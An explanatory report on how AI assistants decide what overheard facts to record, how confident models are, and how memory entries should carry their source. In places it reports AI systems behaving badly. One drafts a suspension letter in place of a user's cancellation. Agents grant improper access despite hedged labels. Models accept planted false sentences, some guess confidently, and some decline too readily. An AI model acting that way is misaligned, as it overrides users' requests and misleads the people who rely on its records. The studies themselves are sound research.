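The best order for a person to answer agents' questions depends on all the questions waiting, so agents that each rank only their own cannot find it. In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that answers and successful searches are always correct, which is more realistic when looking up a missing specification in an order history than when checking a rumour in a mailbox. It also concerns tasks that cannot finish without the answer. But nobody is waiting for Priya's directory entry in January, so the assistant can save its question for a convenient moment and drop it if an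 announcement arrives.

An assistant can be less sure before it acts if someone will notice the act and can undo it. When the assistant moves a collection to three o'clock and tells Lee why, Lee can reverse the change within a minute. A change to the directory is just as easy to reverse, but the person who would want to do so may not find out until the laptop is in Leeds. By then other systems may have copied the entry, and correcting the directory will not correct the copies.

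### Assistants that change too little

A high threshold protects a record from false entries, but current models already leave out much of what they should record. In Tao and colleagues' test, open models captured 15% of the memories they should have extracted from each session, and closed models captured 18%. Of the entries the models wrote, 54% for open models and 61% for closed models matched one the researchers wanted. Some of the rest may have been true but trivial. Raising the threshold for models like these could remove some bad entries, but missing entries already outnumber bad ones.

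A model can also be cautious when it answers questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores in the test for extracting memories, yet it declined 42% of the questions and answered only 42% correctly. Kimi K3 extracted less, but it declined 9% and answered 75% correctly.

Models are especially slow to act on a change that nobody states. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 invented users, who mention events in their lives without saying how their preferences changed as a result. To make the changes realistic, the researchers collected 83,024 ratings from 160 real people over 13 weeks. All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong answers, and the best model reached 52.8% accuracy. Two of the newest models did no better when they saw only the relevant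 conversations, so the length of the history was not the problem. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

A December 2026 study with nine models and 27,720 test items reports a larger gap. Its figures come second-hand from Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an article on an AI-written satirical site, so they deserve less weight than *HorizonBench*'s. Models followed a stated change of preference almost perfectly, but acted on a change implied by an event in only 2.2% to 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.3% for people. On the strictly unambiguous items, people scored 90.0% and models 2.2%. Models that correctly interpreted the event in their written reasoning were no more likely to act on it.

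When the researchers presented the same material as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, accuracy rose by 52 points. The models could evidently make the inference, but the evaluation setting led them to give too much weight to the user's first statement. In the conversational version, they made the opposite error and began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. Suppose Priya mentions that she has handed in her London pass and is looking for a school in Leeds. An assistant that waits for the words "I'm moving" will miss the move, while one that acts too readily on hints may book a removal van without asking her.

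*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) documents assistants overriding users' requests because of earlier conversations. In an experiment with 360 people, users changed direction and asked to cancel something, but an AI drafted a letter suspending it instead, and 75.0% sent that letter. Eleven of those who sent it reported that they had still wanted to cancel in the end. Assistants that openly resisted the request left more tasks unfinished, but the letters people did send were faithful to it. In a record, silently substituting something else for the request is more dangerous than openly resisting it, because the finished entry gives nobody a reason to object.

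Telling a model to be more or less careful probably would not make it respond correctly to the strength of its evidence. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) measured how often models chose a conversational approach suited to what they knew about a user. They did so about 83% of the time when the user's preferences were established, but only 37% when the evidence was uncertain and 48% after the user had revised a preference. The models recognised a suitable approach in a multiple-choice question more often than they produced one. A developer who wants an assistant to ask when it is 51% sure and write when it is 99% sure should therefore have the surrounding software apply those thresholds, and test the result on changes that people imply as well as those they announce.

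### Whether the stakes change what one knows

Evidence good enough for suggesting a train can be too weak for changing a directory. Philosophers disagree about whether higher stakes can mean that someone no longer knows something, or only change what they can sensibly do with that knowledge.

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath's *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002) contains a case about overhearing. A traveller in Boston who is in no hurry asks another passenger whether the train makes all the small stops, such as Foxboro, and the passenger says it does. In a second version, the traveller's career depends on reaching Foxboro, and the traveller overhears a similar conversation. This traveller ought to check before boarding. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action* (2008), defend the principle that, when a choice depends on whether a claim is true, people may treat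 it as a reason for acting if and only if they know it. Together, the case and the principle give this argument:

1. If people know that something is true, they may rely on it when deciding what to do.
2. The traveller in no hurry knows that the train stops at Foxboro.
3. The traveller whose career is at stake has equally good evidence, but may not rely on it.
4. So the second traveller does not know that the train stops there.

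Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment, because it holds that practical matters encroach on knowledge. The two cases are not perfectly matched, since the first traveller was told and the second overheard, but the argument would be the same if someone told the second traveller directly.

Many critics reject the first step. Jessica Brown (2008) describes a surgeon who examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the left kidney. In the operating theatre that afternoon, she stops to check the notes. It seems natural to say that she knows which kidney to remove but should check anyway, because removing the wrong one would be a catastrophe. A defender can answer that hospitals require every surgeon to check because some misremember, so the requirement does not show that it would be wrong for this surgeon to rely on what she knows.

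Another objection is that knowledge would come and go too easily. The relaxed traveller could lose it by taking a phone call about an urgent meeting in Foxboro, and regain it when the meeting is cancelled, without learning anything about trains. Defenders reply that it is at least as odd to say, "I know it stops there, but I'd better find out whether it does."

Surveys give little support to the view that whether someone knows something depends on the stakes. *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (David Rose, Edouard Machery, Stephen Stich and colleagues, 2019) reports that, among people in many countries, raising the stakes did not affect whether they said that someone knew something. Ángel Pinillos (2012) had found an effect by asking a different question, namely how many times a student must proofread an essay before he knows that it contains no typing errors. People gave higher numbers when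 more depended on the essay, but they may have been answering how often he ought to check.

The threshold formula works on either view because it uses probabilities and consequences, not knowledge. The dispute matters more for what an entry should contain, since readers of the same record have different things at stake. A colleague posting a birthday card can rely on weaker evidence of Priya's address than a lawyer serving court papers. If stakes affect knowledge, the colleague could know the address from the entry when the lawyer does not, so the assistant could not mark it "known" for both. If stakes affect only action, both might know the address, but the lawyer should still check it. On either view, the lawyer needs the entry to show how good the evidence is, not just that the assistant decided to write it down.

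The assistant also has to avoid treating its own low-stakes decisions as evidence later. Suggesting a train to Leeds was reasonable when it was 51% sure of the move, but having made that suggestion doesn't make the move more likely when somebody asks where to send the laptop.

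## Whether a model's confidence can be relied on

The probabilities for Sam and Jo were invented, but a working assistant has to get one from somewhere to compare with the writing threshold. The easiest way is for the software to ask the model how sure it is and write the claim if the answer is above 0.9. That is safe only if about nine in ten of the claims the model rates at 90% are true, and if its number refers to the truth of the claim rather than to something easier to judge.

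### Calibration, ranking and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are true. Discrimination is the separate ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones, and a model can have either ability without the other.

Three hypothetical assistants judge the same 100 overheard claims, of which 50 are true. Each records the claims it gives a probability of at least 0.9 of being true. As in the staff directory example, leaving out a true claim counts as 1 unit of harm and recording a false one counts as 9.

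| Assistant | Stated confidence | Calibrated | AUC | Brier score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for every claim | Yes | 0.50 | 0.250 | 50 |
| B | 99% for true claims, 91% for false ones | No | 1.00 | 0.414 | 450 |
| C | 95% for 40 claims (38 true), 20% for 60 claims (12 true) | Yes | 0.86 | 0.115 | 30 |

AUC measures discrimination, here as the chance that a true claim gets a higher number than a false one, with ties counting half. The Brier score reflects both abilities at once:

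Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the stated probability of claim i, and y_i is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A claim rated at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is true and 0.9025 if it is false. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) favour this measure because a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to each claim. If it assigns a claim a probability of 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 100% gives 0.40.

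Assistant B does the most damage, even though it never ranks a false claim above a true one. A developer who knew which claims were true could raise B's threshold to 0.95, and it would then make no mistakes. Raising A's threshold would not fix it. Discrimination is therefore more useful when a developer can set the threshold using claims that have already been checked, and calibration matters more when none have been, as in an assistant's first week in a new office.

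### Four ways for an overheard fact to go wrong

Suppose Sam tells Lee that a supplier's warehouse now closes at four, and the assistant is deciding whether to update the supplier database. Four things must be true for the entry to be right when somebody reads it.

| What has to hold | How it could fail | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sam said these words | The software heard "four" when he said "five" | 0.97 |
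| He meant what the entry will state | He was talking about Fridays only | 0.90 |
| He was right | He had read an old notice | 0.80 |
| It is still so | The supplier has changed its hours since | 0.90 |

The product of these figures, 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, is about 0.63, far below a threshold of 0.9, even though each figure looks fairly safe on its own. If the four figures were equal, each would have to be about 0.974 for the product to reach 0.9.

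Multiplying is exact if each figure assumes that the earlier parts hold, so that 0.8 is the chance that Sam was right, given that he said this and meant it. If the figures come from separate tallies, such as the transcription software's overall error rate and Sam's general record, multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent, which they may not be. Sam may mumble when he is unsure, in which case the software mishears him most often when he is wrong. The failures then overlap, and the chance that all four parts hold is higher than 0.63. That chance must lie between 0.57, if the failures never overlap, and 0.80, the figure for the weakest part. The product also leaves out cases where the assistant has misheard or Sam is mistaken, but the warehouse closes at four anyway. If that happened in 10% of failures, the total would rise to about 0.66.

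Replaying the audio until the wording is certain only raises the product from 0.63 to 0.65, while confirming that Sam was right raises it to 0.79. The last probability, that the hours haven't changed, also falls with time. If a tenth of suppliers change their hours each year, it is 0.9 after one year and 0.73 after three, which lowers the product to 0.51.

A model asked "How sure are you?" could reasonably answer 97%, because the words are in the transcript. But that figure covers only the first of the four parts of the question, and the software would compare it with a threshold meant for all four.

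### How well models know what they know

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. Models also did well on many tasks at estimating the probability that an answer they had proposed was correct. The team then trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before giving one. This ability carried over partly to new kinds of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. The models' estimates that they knew the answer also rose when relevant source material was in the context window. That makes sense when the source is an encyclopedia, but it is less reassuring when the source is something Sam said.

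ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Someone who picks one of the four options at random and states 25% confidence would get an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation.

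The paper concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score matches Claude's to three decimal places, so that comparison shows little. The human result is better evidence that accuracy and calibration differ. One volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% of the answers right against Gemini's 82.7%, yet had almost the same Brier score (0.105). The volunteer made more mistakes but was better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

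A quarter of the questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The stronger models usually gave 25% confidence on these, correctly indicating that their answers were guesses. This is encouraging for facts like Priya's office, about which a model learned nothing in training. But Sam's remark, unlike the kiosk question, gives a model evidence for a plausible answer, which could make it too confident.

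Small models are much worse at this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters tend to state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. Their next-word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that a model's internal signal of whether it is right and its signal for what confidence to state point in unrelated directions. A model can therefore hold useful information about its reliability that its stated confidence does not reflect. Getting that information requires access to the model's internals, which many commercial services do not give.

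Strong models retain some ability to rank their own chances even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUC of 0.714, meaning they ranked a success above a failure about 71% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, even though the model had already left out the problems it thought hopeless. However, an AUC doesn't measure whether the model settled 70% of the conjectures to which it gave a 70% chance.

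### How often models guess when they don't know

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for leading models. It comes from AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced as a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines the rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

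One measure of whether a model's confidence can be relied on is how often, among the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. At their highest effort settings, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models guess much less. Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026) gives a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, up from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which was released shortly before it. At a medium effort setting, Carbon's rate was also 4%.

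The rate covers only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a 59% rate means that it answers about 18 of the other 30 wrongly. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest rates, 8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the most correct answers, at 79%.

The rate isn't a measure of calibration either. A model that is 60% sure of each of ten answers, gives them all, and gets six right is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is four out of four, or 100%. On the benchmark's main score, a wrong answer cancels a right one and declining counts as zero, so answering raises the model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. An assistant with a writing threshold of 0.9 needs much more restraint than this score rewards.

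Still, the gap between 4% and 59% is large enough to matter, and developers can evidently change the rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. The later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may not reflect a reversal, because the firm removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

All these questions concern general knowledge. A model that guesses at a fact missing from its training might also guess at a word missing from a recording, as a medical scribe did when it recorded an inaudible answer as an aspirin allergy. The rate does not measure guesses about recordings, so a developer would have to test for them separately.

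### Confidence in facts taken from documents

*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tests models on a task closer to an assistant's work. The models read reports of cyberattacks and listed the groups responsible, the software flaws involved and the techniques used, giving each item a confidence from 0 to 100. In the main test, two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, stated an average confidence of 80% to over 90%, but only 5% to 32% of their items were correct, depending on the model and the kind of item. The stronger GPT-6.1-Sol was about as badly calibrated.

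The scoring was harsh because the answer key listed only the main items for each attack. In a closer analysis that used language models as judges, Qian estimated that 10.0% of the items matched the key and were relevant, and another 19.9% were relevant but missing from the key. Even if both groups counted as correct, the total would be only about 30%, so harsh scoring doesn't explain most of the overconfidence.

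Few of the errors were inventions. An estimated 1.2% of the items had no support in the report, while 65.6% were names or flaws that the report mentioned only as background. For example, a report might compare an attack with an earlier one by another group, and the model would list that group too. The models' confidence makes sense as a judgment of whether an item appears in the report. Similarly, an assistant could be very sure that someone in the meeting said "Leeds" and still link it to the wrong colleague.

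Qian also measured agreement between repeated samples. The software runs the same request five more times, with some randomness, and counts how often each item comes back. Agreement was much better calibrated than stated confidence. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups answers by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that was right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For software flaws, the error was 0.84 to 0.94 with stated confidence and 0.16 to 0.21 with agreement.

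But agreement shows only that the model reads the text the same way each time. If Sam is wrong about the warehouse, five readings of the transcript will still agree on four o'clock. Qian planted one false sentence in each of 45 cases. When the sentence tied a false flaw to the attack, one model accepted it in 95.6% of cases and the other in all of them. Stated confidence was about as high for planted items as for true ones, and planted items reappeared in 89% of the repeated samples. The models had only the report to go on, so it would be unfair to blame them for believing the sentence, but their agreement is not evidence that the report was right.

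Linking the flaw to the attack is harder to excuse when the planted sentence stated that the two were unrelated. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked them in 26.7% of such cases, and GLM-5.3-Flash did in 4.5%.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its method splits an answer into separate claims, estimates a confidence for each from repeated samples and the model's own checks, and then corrects those estimates. Calibration improved on factual questions, but the method had difficulty with questions that contained a false premise. Office talk is full of premises. If Lee asks, "Who gets Priya's desk when she's in Leeds?", every sample may assume that Priya is moving, whether or not she is.

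Artificial Analysis now also tests probabilities on extracted facts, using 1,500 résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers in part of its Decision Index. The index scores a single question at 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²), where p is the probability the model gives its answer and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For these documents, it scores all 15 answers about a document together as one decision. The formula amounts to trying every threshold t from 0 to 1 and averaging the results, with a gain of 1 − t for acting on a right answer and a loss of t for acting on a wrong one. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine times what a right one gains, as in the staff directory. The average can hide poor results at any single threshold, so a developer should also check the one the assistant will use. Extracting a fact correctly also doesn't make it true, since a résumé can contain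 an invented job title.

None of these tests measures a model's confidence in something one colleague said to another. Qian's reports were written by people trying to be clear, and a résumé is about the person who wrote it. It remains unknown how well a model's confidence would reflect a hedge, a joke or a speaker's tendency to exaggerate, or whether asking about the four parts separately would give better figures than asking once. The only directly relevant result is discouraging, since models' confidence in Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair test was barely related to whether they had named the right source.

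### Numbers or rules about sources

Some developers may conclude that a model's stated confidence should play no part in deciding what to record. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this confidence is generated text like any other, from a model that has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. A rule about sources, such as taking changes of office only from the personnel department, avoids this problem. Anyone can check whether the assistant followed the rule, and a persuasive speaker cannot talk the assistant into an exception.

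Thresholds also transfer poorly to new data. On a newer set of reports, Qian found that agreement between samples still ranked items usefully, but the cut-offs had to be reset. Even the items with the highest agreement were not always correct. When Qian ranked attack groups by agreement, 11 of the top 13 were errors, so a system that recorded only its most consistent findings would have recorded mostly errors at first.

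The reply is that such rules ignore what the source said. If personnel sends a notice that Priya is moving to an office the company closed last year, the assistant should not put it straight into the directory. In a clinic, a rule that only patients and doctors may report allergies would exclude the daughter's remark about penicillin, which is worth recording even at low confidence. Many facts have no official source, and the authority rule that Li, Wang and colleagues tried failed on those. Even with a rule, the assistant has to judge what the source meant. If Priya tells a meeting, "I'm off to Leeds, then," she is the best source on her own plans, but the assistant still has to work out whether she is taking a job there or just catching a train.

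The two approaches are more similar than they look, because a rule that trusts personnel notices assumes that they are nearly always right. An organisation can check this by counting. If 42 of Sam's last 50 remarks about postings proved correct, he is right about 84% of the time, and this estimate doesn't depend on the model's own confidence. It is rough, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Checking a high threshold takes far more data. In the directory example, the assistant should write without asking only if the fact is more than about 97% likely to be correct. If notices were right only 97% of the time, 100 in a row would still be correct nearly 5% of the time. It therefore takes about 100 checked notices, all correct, to show that they exceed the threshold, and a small office may not issue that many in a decade.

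For a record like the directory, the evidence supports letting the source decide what the assistant may enter as fact, and using the model's low confidence only to hold an entry back. A personnel notice with low model confidence would then go to a person, while Sam's remark would stay a provisional note even if the model's confidence in it were 99%. Qian takes a similar approach, using confidence to decide what people should review first but never to settle what is true. This policy keeps out some true entries, including Sam's if Sam is always right. It suits a staff directory but not an allergy field, where a missing entry may do more harm than a false one.

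## How a record should state where a fact came from

A rule that an assistant may record a claim as fact only if it has the right kind of source works only if the record states the source. Readers also need to know the source, because some have more at stake than others, and they may read the entry months later, when everyone has forgotten the meeting.

### What a provenance statement contains

For an overheard fact, a later reader needs seven things.

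| What the record holds | For Sam's remark | What a later reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Sam | Ask him, or consider how he would know |
| Addressee | Lee | See that Sam never vouched for the claim to the company, and ask Lee what came of it |
| Time | 12 January 2026 | Work out whether the claim has had time to change |
| Exact words | "I think Priya's moving to the Leeds office in March" | See the hedge, and judge what "moving" covers |
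| Stated or inferred | Sam stated the move, and the assistant inferred the year | Know which parts have a speaker behind them |
| Steps since | Software transcribed the audio, and the assistant wrote a note from the transcript | Look for mistakes made on the way |
| What would confirm it | A notice from personnel, or Priya's own word | Settle the matter |

A link to the recording could replace several of these rows, but it would stop working if someone deleted the recording, so the entry should also quote what was said.

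An entry should also name anything it depends on. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) deals with records that are accurate when an agent writes them but become unsafe to act on because something else changes. If the assistant notes in January that Priya's post goes to London, it should also note the reason, which is that she hasn't moved yet. Otherwise nobody will think to change the note when she moves.

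### Three versions of Priya's entry

In July, a colleague has to post Priya a contract and looks up her office. Suppose nobody has touched the entry since January.

The first version records only the fact, "Priya: Leeds office, from March." The colleague will probably post the contract to Leeds. If she has doubts, the entry gives no source for her to check.

The second version, "Priya may be moving to Leeds (unconfirmed)," is a vague hedge. It should stop her from posting the contract straight away. But in July it reads as though the move is still to come, and she can't tell who was unsure, or whether they doubted the move itself or only the date. She has to ask Priya, as she would if the entry were blank.

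The third version has full provenance:

> Priya may be moving to the Leeds office in March 2026, but this is not confirmed. The assistant overheard Sam tell Lee in a planning meeting on 12 January 2026, "I think Priya's moving to the Leeds office in March." The quote comes from the transcript, and the assistant inferred the year. Priya or a notice from personnel would confirm the move. This record is due for review by 15 April 2026.

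The colleague can see that the review date passed three months ago and that personnel's records could settle the question. If they still list London, the move has almost certainly fallen through, since nearly all real moves would have appeared there by mid-April. If they list Leeds, the move is confirmed. Either way, she only has to check one more place and doesn't have to interrupt anyone.

The third version is long for an office address, so the directory could show its first two sentences and link to the rest. The link also allows some privacy, because Sam was talking to Lee, and showing his words to the whole company would be a new disclosure even if the move were public. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that blocks an entry from being published to a wider audience if it derives from a private one. The same check should cover the provenance, so that a colleague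 with no right to see the transcript reads only "mentioned in a meeting, not confirmed, ask personnel".

### Languages that make speakers mark how they know

English speakers can leave out how they know something. Kwon, citing the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald, explains that speakers of many other languages cannot assert a claim without marking whether they saw it, inferred it or heard it from somebody. Linguists call these markers evidentials, and many are verb endings.

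In Turkish, a colleague who watched Priya leave with her boxes would say *taşındı*, "she moved". A colleague who heard about it, or found her desk empty, would say *taşınmış*. Tariana, a language of the north-western Amazon, makes finer distinctions. A speaker saying that José has played football chooses among five forms, depending on whether they saw him play, heard the game, inferred it from visible traces, assumed it from what they know of him, or learned it from someone else.

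Designers of records could copy two features of evidentials. First, evidentials are compulsory. Leaving one out in Tariana is a grammatical mistake, and a database can likewise reject an entry whose source field is empty. Second, evidentials mark how a speaker knows something, not how sure the speaker is. Sam could be certain of a move he has only heard about, or unsure of one he inferred from good evidence, so a record needs separate fields for source and certainty.

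The Turkish ending covers both hearsay and inference, but a record should distinguish them. If it marked both as "unconfirmed", a reader couldn't tell whether there was anyone to ask. Evidentials also don't name the speaker or give the date, so a record has to include more than these grammars require.

### Where a claim came from and what supports it

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for describing how something came to exist. PROV has three basic elements. Entities are things, such as a recording, a line of transcript or a directory entry. Activities are processes, such as transcribing. Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible.

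Typed links connect the data, steps and people in a record. In Priya's case, they show that the transcription step used the recording to generate a line of transcript, and that the assistant's note derives from that line. Other links attribute the words to Sam and show that the assistant acted on Lee's behalf. Because the links have standard names, one company's software can follow a history written by another's.

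This history does not show whether the source supports the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that builds on PROV, separates what influenced a result from what is evidence for it. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without justifying it. If Sam was joking when he said that Priya was moving to Leeds for the coffee, a note that she is moving still derives from his words, and a complete PROV history would correctly show that. The record needs a separate link for evidence, and somebody has to judge whether the source really supports the claim.

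### Three memory systems that keep their sources

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, built MEMIR, which treats only claims tied to quoted words as facts. It splits a conversation into verbatim spans, cues such as names and times, and claims. Every claim x has to satisfy

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

where S is the set of stored spans and sup(x) is the set of spans that support x. In words, each claim must point to at least one quotation. When someone asks a question, spans and cues can help to find an answer only through the claims they belong to.

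On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about very long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.26 and the next best system 40.68. MEMIR led on all ten question types. Two of its largest leads were on declining to answer when the conversation held no answer (37.5 against 25.0) and on resolving contradictions (32.3 against 20.6), though both scores are still low. On LoCoMo, an older test, a language model judged MEMIR's answers the best for three of four question types. On the fourth, which requires combining several facts, MEMIR scored 70.2 against the leader's 74.8 with one underlying model and 71.7 against 75.2 with another. Jin and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the model that has to reason across the claims.

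MEMIR's rule guarantees that a claim links to a quotation, but a language model writes the claims, and it could turn Sam's "I think Priya's moving" into "Priya is moving" while citing the right words. Even an accurate quotation proves only that Sam said this, not that Priya is moving.

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TierMem, a system that keeps the raw log behind its summaries. The paper's reason for keeping the log is that a system has to write summaries before anyone knows what the questions will be. A summary might reduce "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", which nobody could use to check whether a snack is safe. Each TierMem summary therefore links to the pages of the log it came from. A small model called a router decides whether the summaries are enough to answer a question, and opens the log if they aren't.

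On LoCoMo, TierMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly, compared with 87.3% when it always used the log and 75.5% when it used only summaries. It read 54% fewer tokens than the log-only version, or about 46% fewer if the router's reading is included. When the system opened the log, the links raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7%. But the router identified only 71.7% of the questions that needed the log, and the system answered the rest from summaries that lacked the evidence.

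The third system stores sourced facts apart from inferences. In *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026), every item has a time, a pointer to its evidence and one of five origins, among them dialogue, document and inference. A separate store holds trusted facts taken directly from the user's notes, without a model extracting them. The system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval, another test of long conversations, and 93.6% on LoCoMo. Zhu and Wu did not test the system without the separation, so the separation's contribution to those scores is unknown.

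Agent Zero Memory also has a "citation lock", which prevents an answer from citing anything the model did not open. Zhu and Wu conclude that the design rules out fabrication. Their definition requires the cited items to support the answer, but the software checks only that the model opened them. A model could open Sam's remark, cite it, and still write that personnel had confirmed the move.

All three results measure how well a system answers questions about a conversation, not whether its record is true. If Sam says Priya is moving to Leeds and a test question is about where she will work in April, "Leeds" is scored as correct whether or not Sam was right. A false entry that no question covers does not affect the score. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, including 26 benchmarks and datasets, and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to result.

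### Whether labels make it safe to record everything

There is a good case for letting an assistant record whatever it hears, provided that every entry is labeled with its source and certainty. Readers know what they have at stake, which the assistant often doesn't. Nobody can predict which detail will matter later, as the peanut allergy shows. Readers can also ignore an entry they doubt, but they can't recover a fact the assistant left out.

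How far this holds depends on how often the label fails. In the earlier example, a false entry that readers take as fact wastes 90 minutes, while a false one they recognise as provisional wastes 2. Leaving out a real move wastes 10 minutes, and a provisional note reduces that to 4. If a share f of readers never see the label or ignore it, a false note wastes 2 + 88f minutes on average, and a true note saves 6 + 4f. The note is worth writing when the probability of the claim is above

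(2 + 88f) / (8 + 92f)

| Readers who miss or ignore the label | Probability needed to justify the note |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 100% | 90% |

Given Sam's remark, the move is 51% likely, so a labelled note about it is worthwhile only if the label fails at most about one time in twenty. Experiments suggest that labels fail more often.

Copying or summarising an entry can remove its label. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two versions with identical sources and hedges. One version put these in a bracketed remark, and the other put them in labelled fields for source, certainty and date. A model then compressed each claim, along with seven other notes, into 25 words or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification in 14.4% of the bracketed versions and 30.3% of the labelled ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 40.8% and 56.1%. A repeat on Haiku with 60 new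 claims gave almost the same difference.

Many of the losses were harmless because the whole claim disappeared. But when Haiku had 25 words for all eight notes, about a fifth of the surviving labelled claims were stated as plain facts, compared with more than half of the bracketed ones. These limits are extreme, and Kwon found little difference between the two forms when the model had more room. Making the note longer without making the doubt clearer did not help. Labelled fields also did badly when sources disagreed, because the form had room for only one source. In one example, sales placed an account in Helsinki and the account plan placed it in Berlin. An entry should allow several sources, each with its own words and date. Software can also copy the fields unchanged and let the model shorten only the claim.

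A model can also ignore a label that stays in the record. Kwon tested five models as agents that controlled access to a system. Given the line "Alice is reportedly an admin", four of them granted 81% of improper requests, the same share as with a flat statement, and the fifth granted 68%. Of the three models whose reasons Kwon examined, two never treated "reportedly" as a sign of doubt. The third, Claude Sonnet 4.6, noted the doubt in 18 of 19 cases and granted the request anyway.

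A warning that the information was unverified helped some models much more than others. When Alice's stored role was out of date, all five models wrongly granted 77% of requests without the warning. With it, the rate fell to 18% for one model and 33% for another, but stayed between 71% and 77% for the other three. An instruction not to trust the entry stopped every wrong grant, but the models then also refused to decide when the entry was correct. Newer models may interpret such caveats better, since GPT-5.4, the strongest in the study, granted only 5% of requests based on hearsay. A safer design is to enforce the distinction in software. For example, the program that prints postage labels can accept only confirmed addresses, so that no model has to interpret a word like "reportedly".

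A label can also name a real source that doesn't support the claim. For *FACTWASH*, Kwon judged memory entries that a model had drawn from business emails. Of the 29 bad entries, 27 were wrong, invented or inferred, although each came from a genuine email. One entry stated that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, but the email had only asked the two of them whether logistics could build a report. Citing that email would have correctly identified the source while making the false entry more convincing. Kwon was the only judge and, on a second pass, gave the same judgment only 70% of the time, so the exact split is uncertain.

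Checking citations automatically is hard. A model that had to quote the source when judging whether it supported an entry caught 8 of the 27 unsupported entries and wrongly flagged 6 others. In another test, a model asked whether entries would mislead a reader passed 14 of the 20 that a person had marked as misleading, often because they kept the "core fact". Quoting the source's exact words in the entry helps because a reader can compare them with the claim without opening the source.

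It is reasonable for an assistant to record overheard facts freely, labelled with their source and whether they are confirmed, in a log or a store of provisional notes that software keeps apart from established facts. It should not do this in a staff directory, where people copy entries and read them in a hurry, and so may drop or miss the label. A label also doesn't make it acceptable to record something private. "Priya has hospital treatment on Thursdays (Sam, unconfirmed)" breaches her privacy as much as the same line without the brackets.

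### Withdrawing a source and everything derived from it

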